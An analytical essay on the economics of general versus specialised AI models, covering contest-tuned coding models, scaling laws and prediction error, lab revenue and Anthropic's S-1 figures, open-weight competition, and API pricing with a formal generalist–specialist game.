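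Specialisation returned in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tuned two of Nvidia's general models, Nano and Ultra, for programming contests. This table shows each model's score in a single attempt, as a percentage of points for the IOI and of problems solved for the other two tests.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
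|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (small), untuned | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, tuned for contests | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra (large), untuned | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, tuned for contests | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM 5.2, another developer's general model | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Tuning made the small model about as good at contests as the untuned large one, which uses roughly eighteen times as many parameters for each token. Tuning helped the large model much less, partly because that model was already good and perhaps also because it received less extra training. Neither tuned model matched GLM 5.2.

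The most impressive result came from a further version of Ultra, which the researchers adapted to the IOI and ran live on the 2026 problems. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it, though the researchers kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

Much of the improvement probably came from the procedure around the model. In each of five rounds, the system wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to write better ones. On the 2025 problems, tuning raised Ultra's single-attempt score from about 273 to 304 points, and the five rounds added another 198. The two effects are hard to separate completely because the tuning also gave the model practice at improving earlier attempts. But *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve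 IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) had already reported a gold-medal score using a similar procedure around gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model from OpenAI. A company can keep such a procedure and put next year's general model inside it, but it has to redo specialised training for each new model.

### Taking one skill out of a general model

The contests show how much a developer can gain by adding specialised training, and Moonshot, a Chinese lab, has measured the effect of leaving some out. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws,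 a version trained with that material included solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model 81 per cent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3 per cent.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with more training after the pretraining stage. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. In the test, the model received a program's source code, a short hint, and three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

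Without Moonshot's cuts to the training material that most obviously taught hacking, the score rose by 57.2 points over Kimi K3. With them, it still rose by 47.7 points, about five-sixths as much. The model apparently learned most of what it needed from the material on programming, because finding a flaw to exploit requires much the same understanding of software as finding one to repair.

Leaving out the obvious data may not be enough to make a model very strong in one field and weak in a neighbouring one if the two share underlying skills, and removing those skills as well would damage the product the lab wanted to sell. But the experiment does not show that a narrow model is impossible. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, and a model that had never seen such material might have done much worse. The cuts also look more effective when measured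 by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Programming and hacking are also unusually close, and a good programming model trained without chemistry data might not have much ability in chemistry.

General models can also be uneven without anyone intending it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks, but an independent test found it far behind them in cyber capabilities, and it was also behind in mathematics. A buyer with a security problem would have learned little from K3's average score. There may be room for specialised models in security. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as Microsoft's answer to big security models, but it also reports that an Anthropic team used Claude, a general model, to break cryptographic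 algorithms.

### Proteins, weather and driving

Language models have an advantage in all the contests above because the problems and answers are text. The best-known specialised systems work on other kinds of data. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together during evolution. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over decades. In the field's main blind test, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, which the organisers regarded as comparable to experiment. Training a chatbot on more web text would not have given it this ability, because prose about proteins seldom specifies where the atoms are.

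Weather forecasting also suits a specialised model, because the data are plentiful and uniform, the right answer arrives within days, and the system only has to forecast the weather. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from 39 years of global weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the next six hours, and repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast. It beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it needed less than a minute on one chip.

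Within these fields, however, the systems have become broader. AlphaFold 3 (2024) handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs as well as proteins, and it improved on existing methods by at least 50 per cent for interactions between proteins and other molecules. Microsoft trained Aurora (2025) on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted the same model to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Using one model for several tasks seems to help when the tasks follow the same physics or chemistry. This supports building a general model of molecules or of the atmosphere, but a lab could build either without moving any closer to AGI.

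Driving is in between, because it requires both special sensors and some common sense about people. In 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo built a research model called EMMA on top of Gemini. EMMA was better at planning a route through traffic, detecting objects and mapping the road when Waymo trained it on all three tasks together than when it learned them separately. This is the reverse of the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about. But EMMA could process only a few camera frames at a time, could not use laser or radar measurements, and required a lot of computation. A car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, so a general model's broad knowledge is of limited use if the model runs too slowly.

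Specialised systems like AlphaFold don't necessarily take business away from a general model. A chemist could ask a chatbot to find a protein that might bind a drug, and the chatbot could run AlphaFold and explain the output. The lab would then sell a general product that covers the task even though its own model can't do it.

### Whether reinforcement learning favours specialists

Pretraining teaches many skills at once from the same text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains in capability to more compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning teaches one skill at a time, the economics of training one model for many skills might change.

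The essay *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* predicts that companies selling specialised models will outcompete those building general ones. It expects AI companies to build a data set and a test for each problem, then use reinforcement learning to adapt a language model to it, producing many models of limited ability. The essay argues that this method is reliable because enough practice on a task has improved performance on that task for decades, while it is far less certain that general reasoning will carry over to distant fields. A company can also protect a private data set more easily than a general discovery, which may leak or be rediscovered by rivals once they know it is possible. The essay adds that models with defined tasks are less likely to pursue aims their makers did not intend. It makes a weaker claim about cost, accepting that which approach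 is cheaper depends on the number of tasks.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a similar account of how models acquire skills. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, where one engineer typically spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed argues that for most work, the internet offers descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself, so a model can read about negotiation without ever having practised it. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the product. Reed also points out that labs have had more than a year to show that reinforcement learning generalises widely, and finds their evidence unconvincing.

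The 2025 contests are some evidence against this. OpenAI's model went from mathematics to programming without modification, so at least some of what it had learned in one field was useful in the other. But mathematics and contest programming are similar, and both have answers that a computer can check, so this is little evidence that learning would transfer to negotiation.

Even if Reed is right that every skill needs its own practice, a lab can still train one model on all the exercises. Moonshot did roughly this with K3.1 Pro, whose reinforcement learning ran jointly across hundreds of task domains, according to Maier. The companies that build the exercises can sell them to the big labs. If a general model can learn a task as well as a specialist once it has the same exercises, a customer has little reason to buy a specialist that is worse at everything else. Small models are the exception,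 because negative transfer is a more serious risk for them.

The work may also be affordable. Ten thousand failures at one engineer-week each take about 200 engineer-years, which at an invented cost of $500,000 a year comes to $100 million, or a tenth of the $1 billion training run in the earlier illustration. A lab with many customers can spread this cost across them, as it does with pretraining. But money does not help where the practice material does not exist, which Reed thinks is the usual case. To get it, a lab would have to put its models to work in real businesses and persuade the customers to share what happened. Reed therefore expects the owners of such data to have more bargaining power than they realise, and suggests labs may enter industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves.

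Another objection is to the essay's assumption that people can split almost any task into parts and give each part to a specialist. Members of a good engineering team spend much of their time explaining their parts to each other, because the best solution to a problem in one part is often in another. Suppose an employee moves abroad, and one model advises on tax and another on employment law. Each answer could be correct by itself, but following both could produce a contract that makes no sense. Noticing this requires understanding both fields, and a model that could do it reliably across many fields would be a general model.

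Business customers do not seem to be rushing to adopt custom reinforcement learning so far. Wang (2026), who works on the underlying technology and admires it, thinks in *Rethinking RL as a Service and the Position of RL Infrastructure* that selling it as a service is probably a bad business for now. Most companies get more for their money from better prompts, software that looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and specialised tools around a leading general model. The same division of labour worked in the programming contests.

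### What predicts the winner

The form of the data is probably the best single predictor of whether a general model will match a specialised one. If people do the work by reading and writing, a general model has already been trained on a lot of relevant text, and extra training on public text adds little. If the work relies on atomic coordinates, air pressure or laser measurements, a system designed for those data has a large advantage, at least until somebody trains a general model on them.

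Who owns the data matters almost as much. The medical models that did no better than their general counterparts were trained mostly on articles that anyone can collect. A hospital with twenty years of its own records has data that no general developer can copy, and it can decide whether to train its own model or let a lab use the records. Benthall and Clark point out that pretraining can cover only the general features of a business, not its private circumstances. They also warn that a supplier may change its model and disrupt an application that used to work. A hospital that has spent months testing a system may therefore want one that stays the same.

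Specialists also do well when a task has a fixed form and plenty of labelled examples, such as finding names in financial agreements. But this advantage is fragile, because the specialist in that example fails when the documents change. High volume and tight limits on response time both favour small models. General models are stronger when requests are unpredictable or when one request combines several skills, such as reading a table, choosing a formula and explaining the result.

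A specialised model competes with the next general model as well as the current one, and in programming the next one arrived within months. Where general models are improving quickly, specialised training has to earn back its cost before they catch up. A specialised model can stay ahead for years if general models are hardly improving or can't use the relevant data.

The imaginary lab with three products would probably sell its general model to programmers with few changes, since the training text is public, the answers are easy to check and the requests vary. For translation, it might offer a small model to customers with millions of routine documents and the general model to those with contracts or novels. In medicine, the general model could handle textbook questions and much of the reasoning about notes, but a hospital that wanted help with scans might need another system, or would have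 to give the lab the data to build one.

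## What a larger model earns and how revenue pays for the next one

A general model that does several jobs well enough to sell still has to earn back what the lab spent on it. Labs keep paying for larger models partly because they can predict, before they commit the money, how well a larger model will guess the next word of a text. That accuracy is only loosely connected to what customers will pay.

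### What a scaling law predicts

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to measure a model's prediction error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the prediction error, also called *loss* or *log-perplexity*. It would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

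A scaling law relates the error to training compute. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

where *L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because people's writing is partly unpredictable.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the floor is 0.5, *b* is 0.1, and a first training run ends with an error of 0.9.

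| Compute, relative to the first run | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.752 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.700 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 0.08 and the third by about 0.05. If the first run cost $100 million and the price of compute stayed the same, the third increase would raise the cost of a run from $10 billion to $100 billion. Each improvement is smaller than the last and costs ten times as much, so the curve is a reason to build larger models only if small improvements are worth a great deal.

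Small reductions in a model's error may well matter, because the gains compound over a passage. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these errors, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the step from 40 to 47 per cent makes the correct passage as a whole more than three million times as probable.

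Labs can also lower the error without spending more, since better training methods change the constants in the formula. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. On the rough assumptions that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million. The final pretraining run may therefore be a small part of a general model's fixed cost *F*, which may consist largely of experiments, staff and later training.

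### Why many tasks improve together

A model needs some medical knowledge to predict the next word of a drug leaflet, and predicting the next line of a program requires keeping track of what the earlier lines did. The error on broad text is an average over a huge number of such problems, so a lab that lowers it usually improves the model on many of them without having to choose which. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the general version of this argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data, though from a distance they may look like a collection aimed at separate abilities.

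Ivanov offers some evidence in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the prediction error of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Models with low error on code also tended to have low error on web text and on a miscellaneous collection of text. A simple formula using only a model's error and release date explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one number.

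A model's average error can still fall when it gets no better in one particular field. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. A lab may know to two decimal places what error its next model will reach without knowing whether the model will be able to do a tax return.

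### What prediction error misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped establish scaling laws and has since criticized relying on prediction error alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that labs use prediction error to set limits on their models. He calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

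The differences can be large. These are the figures for four OpenAI models that Faisal takes from Kaplan's post, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Prediction error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about nineteen months of progress at the frontier, yet the two models have almost the same prediction error. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that prediction error tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

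He also points out that a lab could easily make its error look worse without weakening the model. This matters mainly for regulation, since a lab has no commercial reason to fool itself.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan up to about the end of 2025. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved faster since then. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz mentions the concern that a change in how the models divide text into tokens could distort comparisons with the oldest models. Among Ivanov's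 open-weight models, scores rose by about 13.3 points a year in total, and by about 6.9 points a year when the error stayed the same.

A lab can therefore pay to make a model more capable in at least two ways, and the familiar scaling law covers only one. Reasoning models also write out long workings before they answer, which gives them part of their advantage but raises the cost of every request.

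Predicting revenue from a model's ability adds more uncertainty, because what customers will pay depends partly on their alternatives, which no scaling law includes. Suppose a customer wants help with a twenty-step job in which one mistake spoils the result. If the model's reliability on each step rises from 95 to 98 per cent, its chance of finishing the whole job rises from 36 to 67 per cent, and a customer who was paying nothing might start paying a lot. Another customer only wants to sort e-mail, which last year's model already did well enough, and will not pay extra for the same improvement. Both will pay less if a rival sells an equally good model.

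### Training, selling and training again

In the usual financing cycle, a lab trains a model, sells access to it, uses the sales and test results to raise money, and spends that money on a more expensive model. The lab can report enormous losses while the cycle continues, and its executives have a standard explanation for why these losses need not worry investors.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei treats each model as a separate business. In the simplified example that *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* examines, every model earns twice what it cost to train. The company loses money because it is already paying for a much larger successor. Let *C* be the cost of one model, *r* the multiple of that cost it earns the following year, and *g* the factor by which the next model costs more. Leaving out running costs, the company's result for that year is

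$$rC - gC = (r - g)C$$

Suppose the first model costs $100 million, each successor costs ten times as much, and *r* is 2. In the second year the lab earns $200 million and spends $1 billion, a loss of $800 million. In the third it earns $2 billion and spends $10 billion, a loss of $8 billion. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the annual loss has grown tenfold. The losses end when *r* exceeds *g*, either because revenue improves or because the lab stops increasing its spending so quickly.

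If the $10 billion model earned only $5 billion, the $5 billion loss would be more than four times the combined profit of $1.1 billion on the two earlier models. A record of profitable models is therefore weak reassurance about the next one.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, published in January 2026, tested the idea on GPT-5 and the models OpenAI sold alongside it. It first estimated the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates why this matters with two companies that lost money. Amazon could grow out of its losses because it generally sold CDs for more than it paid for them. MoviePass charged $9.95 a month for cinema tickets that typically cost it more, so its losses grew as it added customers.

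By this standard OpenAI looked more like Amazon. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin* gives Epoch's estimate of the gross margin as 50 per cent, although a passage that the Hacker News user nl quotes from Epoch's study puts it at about 30 per cent. Both figures are below the 60 to 80 per cent typical of software companies. Staff and marketing used up most of that margin. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), a reprint of the study, finds that the gross profit from the GPT-5 models did not cover the cost of developing them, even before deducting staff and marketing. The models had too little time to recover that cost, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

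nl objects that OpenAI should spread part of the development cost over the whole GPT-5 series. This seems right, given how little pretraining changed up to GPT-5.2. It would make GPT-5 look better without showing that the series as a whole made money.

### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which let outsiders check the theory against a leading lab's accounts. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, summarises the filing's revenue figures up to June. The last row comes from CNBC's report on the amended filing of 2 November, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*.

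| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| July to September 2026 | about $17 billion |

Revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. Amodei's example requires about this rate of growth, but it also requires revenue to exceed costs, which for a long time it did not. *Revenue per megawatt*, a post on an investor's blog, puts Anthropic's gross margin in 2024 at minus 94 per cent, with $1.94 spent on compute for every dollar of revenue. If that compute was used to serve customers, the models on sale that year could not have repaid any of their training cost.

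By the second quarter of 2026, *r* had overtaken *g*. Revenue from the models on sale covered their running costs, Anthropic's other expenses and the current cost of developing their successors, leaving an operating profit of $974 million. Hetzscholdt reports that Anthropic spent over two dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but under 50 cents in the second quarter of 2026, or less than about $5.8 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Amodei's account does not require the company to make a profit, because each model can succeed while the company loses money.

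One good quarter is not conclusive, since Tsai quotes figures showing an operating loss of $693 million for the first half as a whole. The net loss of $80.7 billion is much less informative because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation. Company-wide figures also cannot show whether a particular model paid for itself, and a profit at Anthropic is compatible with Epoch's finding that GPT-5 lost money for OpenAI.

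*The End of the Foundation Model Era* alleges a circular arrangement in which cloud companies invest in labs, the labs spend the money on the same companies' computers, and the spending helps to justify a higher valuation. Amazon, for example, put $8 billion into Anthropic while supplying it with chips and cloud services, and by February 2026 it valued its stake at $60.6 billion using its own assumptions. However, customers have evidently paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

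It is much less certain whether revenue will pay for the next models. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, and Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. These sums equal eight to twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments.

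Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Williams considers the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up. If demand is nearing saturation, a better model may not bring in enough new revenue to pay for the next one, but if Mowshowitz is right, a better model is what Anthropic needs. Both explanations would have the same effect on a single quarter's revenue, so it will take several more releases to tell which is correct.

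### A short life and many markets

In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) finds that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. He takes this to mean that new models are the key to growth.

The figure probably overstates how quickly a model becomes worthless. Many customers move to the newest model simply because it is available, and some would have kept paying for the old one. A pretrained model may also stay useful after the product built on it is replaced. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical prediction errors, according to Faisal, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. This suggests that Anthropic built all three on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. The earlier calculation of how many tasks a general model needs may therefore be too pessimistic, because it assumed that a lab repeats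 all of pretraining for each new version.

Even so, a lab cannot count on selling one version for years. Let *D* be what it has to recover from a model, *m* the gross margin and *T* the number of months before customers leave. The model has to bring in monthly revenue of

$$R = \frac{D}{mT}$$

If *D* were $3 billion and the margin 50 per cent, a model that sold for six months would need $1 billion a month in revenue to cover *D*. If a rival overtook it after three months, as arguably happened to GPT-5, it would need $2 billion a month.

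Because each model sells for only a short time, labs have a stronger commercial reason to make it general. A lab selling a narrow model in one market would have to earn the whole $1 billion a month there, while a lab selling a general model in a hundred markets would need an average of $10 million a month from each. The lab can also start selling a general model to programmers immediately, while a hospital is still testing it. If the hospital takes a year to approve each version, it will always be buying a model that most other customers have stopped using, and the lab will have to recover its costs elsewhere.

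Revenue also gives labs a reason to release improvements often. A lab that holds back a finished improvement for six months gives up sales when the improvement is worth most, and a competitor may match it in the meantime. More reinforcement learning on an existing pretrained model lets the lab release something better without first paying to pretrain a new one. Customers then tend to see several moderate improvements a year where they might otherwise see one large one, although the underlying progress may be no smoother.

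### Competition from open-weight models

All of this depends on customers paying for the newest model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, which Jared James Grogan published in March 2026, argues that they will soon have little reason to. Pretraining data are mostly public, the important methods are published, and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. He also argues that each generation improves less and costs more to train. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 70 to 86.4 per cent, a smaller gain than the previous generation's, while the training cost rose more than tenfold.

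The cost comparison understates what DeepSeek spent, because the price of a training run leaves out the experiments and staff that made it possible. The benchmark comparison is also misleading, because a score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models improve. The error rate on MMLU fell from about 30 per cent to 13.6 per cent with GPT-4, and a customer who has to correct the mistakes would notice having less than half as many.

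Prices provide better evidence. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $30 to 10 cents per million tokens in three years, and that a customer can switch models by changing two lines of code. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between open and closed models fell from 8 to 1.7 per cent within a year. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin dropped from 40 to 33 per cent in 2025. A lab that had expected to rely on revenue from an old model for three years would be in serious trouble.

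But Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the quarter when Grogan's paper appeared to about $17 billion two quarters later, the opposite of what he predicted. Compute took a smaller share of revenue over roughly the same period, so the growth did not come simply from selling at a loss. Cheap substitutes for older models do little damage when more than four-fifths of revenue comes from new models. This fits the earlier finding that open models, though far cheaper, handled only a minority of the tokens on OpenRouter.

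The measured gap between open-weight models and the leading models no longer seems to be closing either. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 16.6 for the best models of any kind. At those rates, open models would fall a further two to three months behind each year. Epoch AI's other estimate of 14 points a year for the leading models would leave the gap almost unchanged. Grogan claims that the leaders no longer gain from better pretraining. That was reasonable for the period he studied, when GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, but the prediction error of OpenAI's models has since fallen much faster.

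How long an open-weight model takes to catch up matters more to a lab's finances than whether it eventually does. In the invented example, a model earning $1 billion a month needs six months to recover its cost. If open models take nine months to match it, the lab has three months of profit before it has to cut prices. If they take three months, the lab recovers only half its investment at the original price, and would need either twice the monthly revenue or a much cheaper way to develop the next model.

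## Selling one general model through an API

A lab that has to earn back a model's cost within months needs many customers quickly, and it can't build a finished product for each of them. An API lets it sell the model to all of them, because the customers build the products themselves.

### One request and who pays for it

Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's website why a parcel is late. The retailer's software looks up the order and builds a prompt from the shopper's question, the delivery record and a page of standing instructions about tone and refunds. It sends the prompt to the lab with a key that identifies the retailer's account. The lab's servers check the key, split the text into tokens and place the request in a queue. The chips that run the model handle many requests at once, so the question about the parcel may share a chip with requests about a contract and some code. The model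 writes its answer one token at a time, and the lab sends the text back to the retailer's software, which shows it to the shopper.

The lab charges for each token the model reads or writes. At hypothetical prices of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, a prompt of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 300 cost the retailer 0.9 cents, so 100,000 enquiries a month cost $900. The retailer also pays to make the model useful for its business. Its staff write the instructions, connect the model to the order records, collect examples of good answers, test the results and deal with the shopper when an answer is wrong. The lab pays to train and run the model, and recovers the money through the price per token.

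Leaving adaptation to the customer hardly changes the number of tasks a general model needs to break even, which falls from 21 to 20 in the earlier illustration. The lab gains much more from not having to choose the tasks. Suppose 100 industries might want a language model, five of them will eventually pay $300 million each, and nobody knows which five. A lab that picks ten industries at random and builds a $50 million narrow model for each spends $500 million and earns $150 million on average, because each pick has a 5% chance of earning $300 million. A lab that spends $1 billion on a general model and opens an API earns $1.5 billion, because it can sell to all five industries without knowing in advance which they are. Customers in the other 95 industries bear most of the cost of finding out that the model doesn't suit them.

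If the lab had known the five industries in advance, it could have built narrow models for them for only $250 million and earned the same $1.5 billion. On these numbers, the case for a general model depends on the lab not knowing where demand will be, and it weakens as the lab learns from the market which uses are profitable.

An upgrade to the shared model also reaches every customer's product without anyone rewriting software, although a customer whose prompts relied on a particular behavior of the old model may have to retest everything.

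### OpenAI's announcement of June 2020

OpenAI opened its API with models from the GPT-3 family. OpenAI (2020) contrasted the API with AI systems designed for a single use and described its interface as "text in, text out". A customer could send almost any English text, and the model would return text meant to continue the pattern. Customers could show it a few examples of a task in the prompt, or train it further on their own data or on feedback from users. The companies testing the API included Algolia, which sells search software, Quizlet, which makes study aids, and the discussion site Reddit. Three months later, OpenAI announced that it was also licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft. By then it had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API (OpenAI, 2020).

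In its announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used a published copy. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API, but could not withdraw a model once it was published. The second reason is weaker now that other companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. Revenue and control of misuse both still favour an API, so it's unclear from the announcement which mattered more.

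OpenAI also wrote that it was hard to predict what people would do with its models, and treated this as a reason for caution. The same uncertainty makes a general model commercially attractive.

OpenAI pushed its customers towards narrow products. It reviewed each application before launch and asked how open-ended it was, because a service that let anyone generate large amounts of arbitrary text seemed especially easy to misuse. It considered applications safer if they restricted the topic, limited the length of the text or kept a person in the loop. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an extremely open-ended application of its own.

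OpenAI said in the announcement that the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". Eleven months earlier, it had expected a product to do the opposite. When it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus", and that it would license some of its technology instead. The journalist Brian Merchant quotes the 2019 announcement in a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute that traces the company's history.

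The API let OpenAI earn money without making that change. If it had sold a translation app, its customers would have complained about translations, and its engineers would have spent their time fixing them. The API's customers wanted better search, study aids and moderation, and a better general model was probably the cheapest way to satisfy them all. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, though it had reason to stress how well the API fitted its mission, because it was defending a commercial launch to people who had known it as a non-profit. The explanation implies that OpenAI chose a way of selling that suited a goal it already had.

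### The generalist and the specialist

A lab and its customers divide the revenue as well as the work. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) represent this as a game between a *generalist*, who owns a general model, and a *specialist*, who adapts it to one field.

The generalist begins with a model of performance $\alpha_0$. The players first bargain over $\delta$, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model. The generalist then chooses the model's openness $\omega$, which runs from just above 0, for a model that stays almost entirely on its own servers, to 1, for a model published in full. Finally the specialist decides how far to improve the model, which gives it a final performance of $\alpha_1$. For simplicity, revenue equals final performance. Leaving regulation aside, the generalist's payoff is

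$$U_G = [\epsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega)]\,\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega)$$

The term in square brackets is what the generalist earns per unit of performance. It can charge for a closed model, but an open one brings only a gain in reputation, $\epsilon$. The generalist then subtracts the cost of documenting and releasing an open model, and the cost of hosting a closed one at a rate of $c$. The specialist's payoff is

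$$U_D = [1-\delta(1-\omega)]\,\alpha_1 - \frac{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}{\omega} - c\,\alpha_1\omega$$

A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the specialist has to pay more of the cost of running it. The specialist does best by choosing

$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_0 + \frac{\omega\,[1-\delta(1-\omega)-c\,\omega]}{2}$$

The generalist can work this out in advance and chooses $\omega$ accordingly. The table uses invented values, with an even split of revenue ($\delta$ = 0.5) and both $c$ and $\epsilon$ at 0.1. The weak model starts with a performance of 0.01 and the strong model with 1.

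| Openness | Weak model: final performance | Weak model: generalist's payoff | Strong model: final performance | Strong model: generalist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.283 | 0.047 | 1.273 | −0.458 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.036 | 1.450 | −0.855 |

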